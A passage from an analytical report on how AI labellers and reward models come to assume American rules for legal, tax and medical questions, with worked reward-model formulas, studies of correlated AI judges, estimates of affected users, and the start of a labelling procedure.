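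GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o, losing at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets. *Task Matters* (2025) also found, using only 50 examples, that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when grading. It warns that stronger models may be no safer, but bases that warning on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in the paper's other tests. Lee and colleagues' result is better evidence about grading because they tested GPT-5 as a judge.

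Their references were also artificial. England's ten-day rule is true, and a labeller may well have learned it, so it should be less likely to reject a reference containing that rule than a false one. The plausible substitutes are closer to this case than the random ones, and they usually caused smaller drops. The risk may be greater for a rule that rarely appears in a model's training data, such as Tasmania's three-day deadline for claiming a deposit.

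A labeller that strictly follows the reference answer is useful only when that answer is correct for the user's jurisdiction. Whichever deadline the reference gives, the labeller will reject a response that asks a clarifying question instead of giving a deadline.

### The Polish procurement-law exam

A labeller may still grade wrongly when it is given the jurisdiction and the right answers. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models sit the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment in a fictional case. The official examining committee graded the drafts, and the researchers separately had GPT-4o grade them.

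GPT-4o's prompt gave it the role of a senior adjudicator in Polish law, a marking scheme, and a list of the correct findings with the relevant articles of the law.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's total out of 100 | GPT-4o's total out of 100 | Committee's score for legal provisions out of 30 | GPT-4o's score for legal provisions out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
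| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three models failed by the committee's marks and passed comfortably by GPT-4o's. The two sets of marks were close only for language and style, where GPT-4o gave every draft 8 out of 10 and the committee gave 7, 7 and 3.

GPT-4o's comments on Bielik's draft suggest what went wrong. According to the list of correct findings, the public buyer should have asked the bidder for its missing documents under Article 107(2). Bielik relied instead on Article 107(3), which concerns a ban on adding documents. GPT-4o flagged the wrong citation as "a minor discrepancy" and gave the draft 28 points out of 30. The committee, however, found that Bielik had misidentified the central legal issue.

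The committee knew that AI systems had written the drafts, which may have made it stricter. But that can't easily explain why its marks spanned 29 points while GPT-4o's spanned only five. Still, the comparison involved only three drafts from one exam, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

The prompt named Poland, so the exam is evidence about whether a labeller can judge an answer's use of Polish law when it knows that Polish law applies. It doesn't test whether a labeller assumes the wrong jurisdiction. GPT-4o could recognise text that sounded like a Polish judgment, but it gave almost full marks for legal content that the examiners considered worthless.

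### Checking claims by web search

A labeller with web search could look up the English rule instead of relying on memory, but this may not solve the problem. *WildSEEK* checked facts with Loki, an open-source program that splits an answer into separate claims, decides which are worth checking, writes search queries, retrieves evidence and judges whether the evidence supports each claim.

The software can lose the user's location at the first step. Suppose our tenant says she rents in Leeds, and the assistant replies, "Your landlord has ten days from when you agree on the amount." Unless the software adds "in England" to the claim, it may search only for how long a landlord has to return a deposit. If the results are mostly American, the labeller may conclude that the evidence contradicts a correct answer.

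The opposite error is even easier to make. A labeller that looks only for supporting evidence will accept "21 days" for the tenant in Leeds because the California Courts website gives that figure, even though California law doesn't apply in England.

The search results may also keep a labeller from noticing that information is missing. *Knowing but Not Showing* found that retrieved text improved models' answers but did little to help them recognise ambiguous questions, and sometimes made them less likely to do so. A clear page of Californian law could similarly make the deposit question look settled to a labeller.

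The results in *WildSEEK* are consistent with American claims passing a fact check. With search, GPT-5.4's failure rate for US bias on factual questions rose from 4.9% to 8.0%, while its factuality score rose slightly, from 0.890 to 0.896. Claude's failure rate doubled, but its factuality score fell only from 0.878 to 0.852. This is weak evidence, because most replies showed no US bias and would have kept the average factuality score steady anyway.

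A labeller that scores answers by the share of claims it can verify also has no basis for crediting a clarifying question, such as "Which country or state do you rent in?", because the question contains no claims.

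## What the wrong labels teach the reward model

A reward model fits its scores to many thousands of labels, so one wrong label does little harm, but wrong labels that all favour the same jurisdiction can do much more harm.

### From labels to scores

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that a labeller prefers one answer to another. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the rewards for two answers to the same question, then

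*P*(*a* beats *b*) = exp(*r*(*a*)) / (exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*)))

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.72, raised to the power *x*. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%.

Only the gap between the rewards matters, because adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged. Training a reward model is therefore "logistic regression on reward differences", as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. The software adjusts the rewards to make the recorded labels as probable as it can. When many labels cover the same pair, and a share *p* of them favour answer *a*, the best-fitting gap is

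*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If 90% of labels favour the English deposit rule over the Californian one, the reward model learns to score the English rule about 2.2 higher. Developers seldom collect many labels for one pair of answers, but a reward model also learns from similar questions, so *p* can stand for the share of labels favouring the English rule across all the deposit questions in a training set.

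### What an answer is worth to users and to the labeller

When a question names no place, an answer's value depends on how many of the people asking it live where the answer is right. Let *right*(*a*, *j*) be 1 if answer *a* gives the correct rule for jurisdiction *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. Summing over jurisdictions,

*users' value*(*a*) = Σ *share*(*j*) × *right*(*a*, *j*) − *cost*(*a*)

*labeller's value*(*a*) = Σ *weight*(*j*) × *right*(*a*, *j*) − *cost*(*a*)

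Here *share*(*j*) is the proportion of users who come under jurisdiction *j*, and *weight*(*j*) is how likely the labeller is to judge by that jurisdiction's rules. The cost covers drawbacks such as length. The two formulas differ only in their weights.

The following example uses invented numbers. Answer S is short and gives only the US rule. Answer L gives the US, UK and Australian rules, and receives a penalty of 0.10 for its length. The example assumes that each country has a single rule, which isn't true of deposits.

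| Jurisdiction | Share of users | Labeller's weight | Is S right? | Is L right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 20% | 3% | No | Yes |
| Australia | 15% | 1% | No | Yes |
| Elsewhere | 25% | 1% | No | No |

For users, S is worth 0.40 and L is worth 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.65. For the labeller, S is worth 0.95 and L is worth 0.95 + 0.03 + 0.01 − 0.10 = 0.89. The labeller therefore ranks L, the longer answer, second even though it is better for the people asking.

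The labeller may be able to state the British and Australian rules correctly, but it ranks L second because it gives them too little weight to justify L's extra length. Both answers include the US rule, so L scores higher only if Britain and Australia together get more than 10% of the weight. They account for 35% of users, but the labeller gives them 4% of the weight.

Real labellers may have a weaker default than this one. When Wang and Suresh told models to give a single answer, 16% of replies to English prompts described the rules of countries other than the United States and China. A labeller that gave those countries 16% of its weight could rank the answers either way, depending on how much of that 16% went to Britain and Australia.

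### When the labeller compares answers

Suppose the labeller picks the better of the two answers instead of scoring each one. For each label, it draws one jurisdiction at random, according to the weight it gives each, and judges both answers by that jurisdiction's rules. If only one answer is right under those rules, that answer wins. If both are right or both are wrong, S wins because it is shorter.

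This labeller then picks L only when the country drawn is Britain or Australia. It picks S 96% of the time, so S's reward is about 3.2 higher than L's.

A labeller that drew jurisdictions in proportion to the real users would do better, but it would still pick S for the 40% of users in the United States and the 25% elsewhere, or 65% of the time. The worse answer would still get the higher reward, by about 0.6.

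This happens because a comparison doesn't record how much worse the losing answer is. Of every 100 users, 65 are slightly better off with S, by 0.10 each, because they have less to read. The other 35 are much better off with L, by 0.90 each, because S gives them the wrong rule. Choosing L loses 6.5 in total and gains 31.5, but each user counts as one vote in a set of comparisons.

| Labeller's weights | Average of scores | Comparisons |
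|---|---|---|
| Match the users | L ahead by 0.25 | S wins 65% of labels |
| 95% United States | S ahead by 0.06 | S wins 96% of labels |

Recording scores instead of winners would correct the ranking in the table's top row, but not in the bottom row, where the weights are wrong. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for recording how strongly people prefer an answer, which it measures by how much they would be willing to pay. Anthropic's early labellers also recorded how strong their preferences were, but the developers discarded that information before training.

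### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general result about labels like these. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is not part of the reward model's input. In the deposit example, the hidden context is the jurisdiction the labeller had in mind.

The paper's example is an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' preferences teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously hurts those who need the money.

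The researchers showed that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. With *N* possible answers, the Borda count of answer *a* is

*BC*(*a*) = (1 / *N*) × Σ *P*(*a* beats *b*)

where the sum runs over the answers *b*, and each probability is an average over the hidden context. One answer receives a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. The averages use the labeller's weights, so the users' shares affect the result only if the labels reflect them.

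The proof assumes a finite set of answers, unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score independently of the others. Real training meets none of these conditions fully. The assistant usually produces only a few answers per question, and because a reward model is a neural network, changing one score tends to change others. The theorem therefore describes an ideal case that real reward models may only approximate.

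Ranking by Borda count is the same as a majority vote when there are two answers, but can give a different result when there are more. In one of the researchers' examples, answer A has the highest average value and beats each of its two rivals, B and C, 60% of the time, but B receives the highest reward because it beats C 90% of the time.

The other answers in the training set can therefore change whether S or L ranks higher. Suppose a developer adds short answers that are wrong everywhere, and the labeller splits exact ties evenly. If the labeller's weights match the users, L beats each of these answers 75% of the time and S beats each 70% of the time, so L overtakes S once there are seven. With the labeller that gives 95% of its weight to the United States, L would overtake S only once there were 62.

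Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons do give the same order as average value when the hidden context adds variation that is independent for each answer and has the same distribution for all of them, subject to a mild technical condition. With jurisdiction, the distributions differ, because S is right for 40% of users and L for 75%. The variation isn't independent either, because L is right whenever S is.

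Even a better algorithm cannot always recover the average values from comparisons alone. Suppose answer A is always worth 0, and answer B is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the rest. B is better on average but wins only half the comparisons. If B were worth 1 to half the users and −3 to the rest, it would have a lower average value than A and still win half. The labels would be identical in both cases, so no algorithm could use them to tell the cases apart.

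### Random errors and a shared default

Random labelling errors usually weaken what a reward model learns without reversing it. If a share *p* of correct labels favour an answer, and a share *ε* of all labels then flip at random, the share favouring it becomes

*p*′ = *p* + *ε*(1 − 2*p*)

Suppose 90% of labels favour the English rule for tenants in England. If a quarter of the labels flip, 70% still favour it, and the reward gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.8. If 45% flip, only 54% favour it and the gap falls to 0.16, but the English rule still has the higher reward. The order reverses only if more than half the labels flip.

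*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes noise differently, as a labeller who behaves as though all the reward gaps were smaller. If the gaps were halved, a labeller who picks the better answer in a pair 90% of the time would still pick it 75% of the time.

Experiments with random noise give similar results. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with 25% random noise scored 80% on the benchmark RewardBench, close to the result without noise. With entirely random labels they scored 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also reports that "systematic" noise did little harm, but it uses the term for calibration errors, not for a default that favours one kind of answer. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the overall trend in learning persisted when noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The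 paper suggests that more samples are needed for the noise to average out.

A shared default jurisdiction can reverse the reward model's ranking of answers because the errors it causes fall on the same kind of question. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 pairs set a correct local rule against an American one, and the labeller wrongly picks the American rule in 1,900 of them. If it made no other mistakes, its overall error rate would be only 1.9%. The same number of errors spread at random across all the pairs would barely matter, but here they make 95% of the relevant labels wrong, and the reward model learns to prefer the American rule.

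Simulated errors are also often concentrated where two answers are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes mistakes more likely when two answers have similar scores, as they might be for a tired human labeller. But a default jurisdiction causes errors even when the answers are far apart in quality. A labeller that assumes our tenant in Leeds is American will confidently choose the Californian rule, although only the English one is right.

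### More labels and more judges

Extra labels reduce random variation but don't correct a labeller's default. With 100 labels from the example's labeller, the share favouring S would typically fall within about two percentage points of 96%, and with 10,000, within about 0.2 points. The developer would have a more precise estimate of the labeller's preference, but that preference would still be the reverse of the users' ranking.

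Adding judges has the same limit. If three judges each draw a jurisdiction independently from the 95% American weights, the majority picks S 99.5% of the time. Voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win because each judge is more likely than not to choose it.

AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes as one another, so a panel is worth less than its size suggests. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel of *n* is worth:

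*effective number* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to preference pairs. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each over 90% accurate on RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

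Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Even with access to the correct answers, established methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

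Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing strong and weak models. Six frontier judges were worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five open models raised this to 3.8. It is doubtful that mixing models would help with jurisdiction. Neither study tested this, and all seven models in Wang and Suresh's audit, from American and Chinese developers, shifted towards American rules when the prompt was in English.

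A developer could at least use disagreement between labels as a sign that something is missing from the question. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer, and used it to estimate how much of the variation in value the visible text explains. For one version of the model, the figure was 89% on helpfulness labels and 77% on harmlessness labels, but 53% when they mixed the two without marking which was which. This method works only if labels disagree, which they rarely do if the labeller picks S 96% of the time, and never do if it always assumes the United States.

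### From the reward model to the assistant

Reinforcement learning can turn a small reward gap into a strong tendency to give the higher-scoring answer. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) analyses the ideal solution, in which training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by exp(*β*Δ), where Δ is the reward gap and *β* is larger when the developer penalises drift from the original model less.

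Suppose the assistant starts out equally likely to give S or L. With *β* = 1, it ends up giving S 96% of the time if the gap is 3.2, and 65% of the time if the gap is 0.6. With *β* = 5, even the smaller gap leads to S about 96% of the time. So under strong enough optimisation, a labeller whose weights match the users could produce almost the same assistant as one with an American default.

Dierking and colleagues also trained three models towards one side of cultural-value questions, such as individual choice against loyalty to the group. They trained all three on example replies, and also used direct preference optimisation with one and reinforcement learning with another. The models came to favour the trained side by default, including on topics not covered in training. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to. Most of these failures occurred on questions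 where the models could no longer identify which answer matched the instruction.

If the same happened with jurisdictions, labels that favour American rules could make an assistant's answers worse even when the tenant says she rents in Leeds. *Location Not Found* reports a pattern consistent with this. When prompts named the place, the more accurate models made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors were American answers. That could also happen because better models make far fewer mistakes of other kinds.

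Some repair may be possible. A short round of training in recognising the two sides raised the Llama model's recognition and its ability to follow instructions from near zero to over 90%, though its default barely changed. These experiments show what preference training can do, but they concerned values and used deliberately one-sided data, so they don't show how it has affected answers about tenancy law.

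### Evidence from trained models

No published study appears to have trained reward models on the same answers while changing only the jurisdiction the labeller assumed. The evidence that preference labels cause models to assume a particular jurisdiction by default is therefore indirect.

*CARE* (2025) provides the best evidence that such labels can change answers about particular places. It trained models on human preferences about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, which improved their answers on those cultures more than general preference sets with 3 to 17 times as many pairs did. The training helped stronger models but not weaker ones, which suggests that preference labels can bring out knowledge a model already has but can't supply what is missing. The labels came from people and the questions were about culture, so the study doesn't show that AI labellers create a legal or medical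 default.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, had a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences score answers to questions such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of 21 countries had a correlation of 0.93 with how favourably Americans rated them in a 2017 Gallup poll. This is what one would expect if an AI labeller had passed on an American outlook.

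However, a reward model starts as a language model, so it may have inherited its preference from its original training text rather than from the labels. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) favours that explanation for a related bias. The reward models it discusses leaned towards Chinese or English, depending on which language had dominated their base model's training.

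Comparisons between base and tuned models, including the one in *Location Not Found*, can't separate these causes, because tuning combines several steps and developers disclose too little about them. *Whose Norms?* (2026) calls its own comparison correlational because the published model descriptions don't reveal the full training data or the reward criteria.

Ryan and colleagues also found that the assistant trained with the GPT-4-based reward model did not adopt the reward model's ranking of countries, but stayed close to its base model's ranking. They suggest that questions about countries didn't come up in preference training, so the reward model could not influence the answers. If so, a bad label on a deposit question would matter only if the developer trained the assistant on similar questions. The models that Dierking and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions did apply a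 learned preference to new topics and to answers in their own words, but the new questions concerned the same values. So it is hard to predict whether an American default learned from deposit questions would spread to questions about dismissal or drug doses.

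## Which users are disadvantaged

When an assistant assumes that a user lives in the United States, the harm depends on where she lives, which language she writes in, and whether she knows the local rules well enough to catch a mistake. A user in Ohio who asks about federal income tax loses nothing, but other users can lose a good deal.

### Who loses, and why

English speakers outside the United States are at a disadvantage because the language of their questions is weak evidence of where they are. A question in Japanese very probably comes from Japan, but one in English could come from Leeds, Toronto, Lagos or Los Angeles, and models that answer for a single country usually apply American rules. Canadians also have fewer clues that an American answer is foreign, because they too pay in dollars and share much of their everyday vocabulary with Americans.

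People in small countries that share a language with a larger one risk getting the larger country's rules, as when a model applies French rules to a question from Mali. Naming their country may not help if the model never learned its rules. Developers can also easily overlook these users, because chatbot use is lower in poorer countries. Anthropic found that countries with 1% higher GDP per head had about 0.7% higher Claude use per working-age person. If a developer weights errors by the number of users affected, mistakes about Mali will count for very little, even if the labeller doesn't assume American rules by default.

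For migrants and students, the problem is often that a model assumes the law of their home country instead of defaulting to American law. Suppose a student from Chengdu rents a room in Los Angeles and asks about her deposit in Chinese. American rules would at least be from the right country, but Wang and Suresh found that models hardly ever described American rules in reply to Chinese prompts. She would do better to ask in English. If she rented in Leeds, though, asking in English might only replace a Chinese rule with a Californian one. Wang and Suresh warn that such users may contact the wrong agency, follow a procedure that doesn't apply to them, or overlook a right they have.

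In federations, users are disadvantaged when their state's law differs from that of the best-known state. Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026) attributes 37.2% of Australian use to New South Wales and 30.8% to Victoria. Subtracting these and the figures for the other mainland states and Canberra leaves about 0.7% for Tasmania and the Northern Territory together. Since Australia accounts for 1.6% of worldwide use, those two places produce roughly one Claude conversation in 9,000. A developer who tested a model on 1,000 conversations, sampled in proportion to use, would probably not see any from Tasmania.

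Americans can be disadvantaged too. A tenant in Ohio gets the wrong answer if a model assumes she is in the United States but gives her California's deposit rule.

### How many people could be affected

The United States accounted for 21.6% of Claude use in Anthropic's 2025 figures, the largest share of any country. The other 78.4% came from elsewhere, but that figure overstates exposure to the American default because many of those users write in languages other than English.

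Comparing countries where people are likely to write in English gives a better estimate. *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for each country's share of Claude use as 7.2% for India, 3.2% for Britain, 1.9% for Australia and between 2.1% and 2.6% for Canada.

| Countries counted | Combined share of Claude use | Part of it from the United States | Part of it from elsewhere |
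|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, Canada, Australia | 28.8–29.3% | 74–75% | 25–26% |
| The same four and India | 36.0–36.5% | 59–60% | 40–41% |

As a rough estimate, between a quarter and two-fifths of English-language use may come from outside the United States. The row with India overcounts because it treats every Indian conversation as English. Both rows leave out Ireland, Nigeria, the Philippines and everyone who writes in English from countries where it isn't the main language.

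Other products may have a different mix of countries. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* reports that India had 100 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. That is about 12.5%, well above India's share of Claude use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which covers messages up to September 2026, ranks countries by messages per person, so it can't be used to calculate each country's share of all messages.

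Countries' shares of Claude use also change over time. India's share had fallen to 5.8% in November 2025, according to Anthropic, and Australia's had fallen to 1.6% by February 2026. Yet Tarre (2026), in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*, reports that by July Australians used Claude more per person than people in any other country.

A country's share of all conversations may not match its share of questions about law, medicine, tax and money. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude conversations in February 2026, and personal use of all kinds made up 42%, according to Anthropic (2026). People in lower-income countries tend to use Claude more for computing, so India's share of tenancy questions could well be smaller than its share of conversations.

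To get from users to wrong answers takes two more quantities:

*share of answers based on American rules for users elsewhere* = *o* × *c* × *e*

Here *o* is the proportion of jurisdiction-dependent questions for which the model has no information about the place, *c* is the chance that it then answers by American rules, and *e* is the proportion of users outside the United States. For English, *e* is roughly 25% to 40%. In Wang and Suresh's results, *c* was 23.6% with no system prompt and 74.5% when models had to give a single answer.

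| Questions with no information about the place (*o*) | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6% | 30% |
| Half | 3% | 15% |
| One in ten | 0.6% | 3% |

The biggest unknown is *o*, because nobody seems to have published how often people leave the place out of such questions or how often the product then fills it in. The companies could find out, since Anthropic already sorts anonymised conversations by topic and could count the tenancy questions that mention a place. The values of *c* are also uncertain because they come from prompts that read like encyclopaedia headings. Some American answers are also right elsewhere, so not every answer counted in the table is an error.

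The calculation doesn't cover migrants who write in another language. Usage figures by country don't show who writes in which language, so any estimate for these migrants would be a guess.

### What the documented cases show

In September 2025 the British consumer group Which? put 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. Its experts reviewed 228 answers and gave the tools overall scores from 55% (Meta AI) to 71% (Perplexity). Which? found many errors, but most of those it describes were not answers for the wrong jurisdiction.

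One question asked how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a British tax-free savings account, and the allowance is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot failed to check the figure, which was a planted mistake, and gave advice that could have led someone to break the limit. No foreign rule was involved. Three tools also misunderstood a British code on slow broadband, which only some providers have signed. Two of them applied the right country's rule too widely, claiming that customers could leave any contract without a penalty.

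ChatGPT said that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area. That is true for people travelling on a visa, but Which? points out that UK residents don't need a visa, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

The clearest example is in *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin's article on the same test, which reports that the tools commonly failed to recognise that rules can differ between parts of the UK, particularly on legal questions. The article doesn't say how often this happened, or whether the tools gave English rules to people in Scotland or just didn't mention the difference.

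In one clear case, an AI tool gave a Canadian resident tax advice based on American rules. CanadianSME's *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season* quotes Darren Lewis, an accountant in Oakville, Ontario, whose client was convinced that a tax-planning technique would work for him. The client showed the firm his prompt and the AI tool's reply, which was plainly about US tax. Lewis says the technique would not have applied to a Canadian resident and could have caused problems with the client's filing. The accountants caught the mistake before the client used the technique.

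This is a single anecdote from an article promoting Dext, a bookkeeping software company that sells an AI product. Wang and Suresh cite the article as describing accountants who corrected such advice, but only one of the three accountants it quotes describes a wrong-country error. Their other example, about foreign law in British employment disputes, comes from a vendor's guide and is even weaker evidence.

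The same article misstates a survey finding when it says that half of businesses lost money because of incorrect AI advice. According to Fintech.ca (2026), the survey found only that half of the 500 accountants and bookkeepers questioned *knew of* businesses that had lost money this way. Dext commissioned the survey, and the published results don't show how many of the errors involved another country's rules.

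*Accountants are swamped with AI tax slop* (Balakrishnan, 2026), an independent report, quotes a financial adviser in British Columbia who often sees chatbots get Canadian rules wrong on capital gains, dividends and withdrawals from RRSPs, a type of retirement account. Some of those errors could be American rules presented as Canadian ones, but the article doesn't say so. Most of the mistakes in the survey concerned business expenses and payroll, which a chatbot can get wrong without confusing one country's rules with another's.

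Americans get bad tax advice from chatbots too. The experts in CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* worry mainly about outdated rules, because government websites keep old guidance online and Congress has recently changed the law. Canadians can also receive outdated advice, and they risk getting advice meant for another country.

None of these reports describes anyone who lost money, missed a deadline or was physically harmed because a chatbot applied another jurisdiction's rule. The Oakville case shows that real users encounter this error, but how often it harms them is unknown.

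### How serious each error is

The table ranks four possible errors by how bad the result could be and how hard it would be to undo.

| Error | Worst plausible result | Can it be put right? | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong emergency number | Death or lasting injury | No | A mobile phone that recognises 911 or 112 |
| Wrong medicine rule | Organ damage, or an infection that gets worse | Sometimes | The packet, a pharmacist or a doctor |
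| Missed tribunal deadline | Loss of the whole claim | Rarely | An adviser, if the worker asks in time |
| Wrong tax rule | Extra tax, interest and penalties | Usually, at a cost | An accountant or the tax office |

A wrong emergency number ranks as the most serious error because a delay of minutes can cause irreversible harm, though mobile phones make it less likely that a wrong number will delay help.

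Some medicine rules matter much more than others. If a model tells someone in Boston that a pharmacy can fill a prescription for metamizole, the pharmacy will refuse and the error will have no further effect. But people take paracetamol at home without asking anyone. A 45-kilogram adult in France who follows the American limit of 4 g a day would exceed the French maximum for her weight by nearly half. One day at that dose will not harm most people, but the safety margin is smaller for someone who keeps taking that much or already has liver damage.

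A worker who misses a filing deadline can lose her whole claim, and she can rarely undo the mistake. American federal law usually gives workers 180 or 300 days to file a discrimination complaint. A British worker who relied on either figure would miss a limit of three months minus a day. If the limit has since risen to six months, 180 days would fall just within it, but 300 would still be too late. Tribunals can extend the limit in some circumstances, but a worker can't count on an extension because a chatbot misled her. Worse, a model that describes American at-will employment may convince a British worker that she has no claim, so she never looks for the deadline.

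Tax errors are probably more common than any of these and usually easier to repair, since people can amend a return or pay what they owe with interest. The taxpayer still bears the cost. A tax director interviewed in CBS News' *AI tools like Gemini and Copilot can't do your tax return* says the US tax authority holds filers responsible even if a chatbot misled them. He recommends a professional for anyone who files in several states. Overpayments may never be corrected, because someone who doesn't know about an allowance has no reason to claim the money back.

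This ranking does not account for how many people each error affects. A small tax error that affects a million people could do more total harm than a wrong emergency number that affects ten, but the figures needed to compare them don't exist.

### Who can notice the error

The Oakville client believed the reply and took it to his accountant without realising that it was about another country. Someone who uses a chatbot because she can't afford an accountant has nobody to check which country the answer applies to.

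Some wrong-jurisdiction answers are easy to spot. A Briton who reads about the Internal Revenue Service will probably notice the mistake. But the tenant in Leeds has no reason to suspect "Your landlord has 21 days" unless she has rented in England before and remembers the process. The people best able to notice the error are therefore those who already know roughly what the answer should be. Recent migrants are the least able to notice it, and they may also have the most reason to ask.

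No study appears to have measured how often users notice that an answer is wrong for their jurisdiction. Wang and Suresh say they tested models' output, not whether people trust it or act on it. They expect that users will have to detect the errors themselves.

The nearest evidence is about trust. In a survey of 4,189 British adults for Which?, 51% said they used AI to search the web. Of those, 47% trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did 65% of frequent users. About a fifth of people always or often relied on AI for medical advice, and about one in eight for legal advice. This level of trust suggests that many people won't check whether an answer uses a rule from another jurisdiction. It doesn't prove that they would miss one, since someone can trust a tool in general and still doubt a strange answer.

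Users may not accept a correction even from an expert. Balakrishnan reports that about 70% of the accountants in the Dext survey said clients used AI output to challenge their advice.

Which? advises people to tell the tool whether they mean England and Wales, Scotland or the whole UK, and not to assume that it will work this out. This is good advice, but someone who thinks there is one British rule on deposits has no reason to follow it.

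### The case for a majority default

When an assistant has to guess a user's country, there is a reasonable argument for choosing the most common one. On the figures above, Americans make up roughly three-fifths to three-quarters of users in the main English-speaking markets, so guessing the United States would be right more often than any other guess.

The date can improve the guess further. Anthropic (2026) reports that tax conversations were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Someone who asks about a tax return in English that day is especially likely to be American, but could still be Canadian, since most Canadians have to file by 30 April.

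Assistants may also have to guess the jurisdiction less often than the audits suggest, because many products supply an approximate location. The Which? test is consistent with this, since its researchers used a British internet address and the errors they describe on broadband, builders and flights don't include applying American law. But Which? published only a selection of errors, and several of its questions contained British terms, so the location may only partly explain the result. A location in the app also doesn't help a labeller who sees only the text of the question. The assistant may receive our tenant's location in Leeds but still have been trained on labels from people who assumed California law applied.

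Caution also disadvantages some users. Every clarifying question delays the Americans for whom the default was right. Wang and Suresh, who favour asking, accept that frequent questions cause friction and may burden newcomers who don't know the local terms. Answers that cover several countries are longer and harder to read.

How much this matters depends on what a wrong answer costs. If asking costs every user *k*, and a wrong default costs *H* to each of the share *e* who live elsewhere, then asking is better in total when

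*H* > *k* / *e*

If a clarifying question takes each user 15 seconds and a quarter of users live outside the United States, assuming that everyone lives there is better only if a wrong answer harms each user abroad less than losing a minute would. If only one in ten of those users would believe the wrong answer, the threshold rises to ten minutes for each person who believes it. The assumption is clearly better for a pub-quiz question about the drinking age, but asking is far better for a tribunal deadline or a disputed deposit.

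The argument also works only where Americans share a rule. It is strongest for federal income tax and nearly as strong for at-will employment, where Montana is the exception. For deposits, a default to California law gives the right deadline for about one American in nine, plus residents of any other states with the same deadline, so it does not suit a majority.

The total number of errors doesn't show which users get the wrong answers. An assistant that always assumes the same jurisdiction keeps making mistakes for the same people, whereas random guesses would spread the mistakes across users. For example, a tenant in Tasmania who gets the wrong rule about her deposit is also likely to get the wrong answer about her job.

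## How to label these questions correctly

A developer can prevent many wrong-jurisdiction labels by deciding which jurisdiction's rules apply before anyone grades an answer. The table sets out a six-step procedure. Nobody appears to have tested all six steps together, but there is evidence about most of them.

| Step | Input | Output | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check whether the answer depends on jurisdiction | The question | Yes or no | The model repeats one country's rule for every country |
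| 2. Fix the jurisdiction | The conversation, and where the intended users live | A place in the prompt, or "unknown" | A clue points to the wrong place |
| 3. Find the rule | The question, the place and the date of the events | A short, dated extract from an official source | The extract is old or foreign |
| 4. Choose the labeller | The question and the extract | An expert, an AI labeller or no label | The labeller can't apply the rule |
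| 5. Grade the answers | The answers, the extract and a rubric | A score or a preference | The rubric rewards asking when there is no need |
| 6. Audit the labels | Pairs of prompts that differ only in jurisdiction | A flip rate | The labeller matches place names instead of checking rules |

Suppose our tenant in Leeds asks an assistant in October 2026, "I went freelance in May. When is my first tax return as a freelancer due?"

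### Step 1: Check whether the answer depends on jurisdiction

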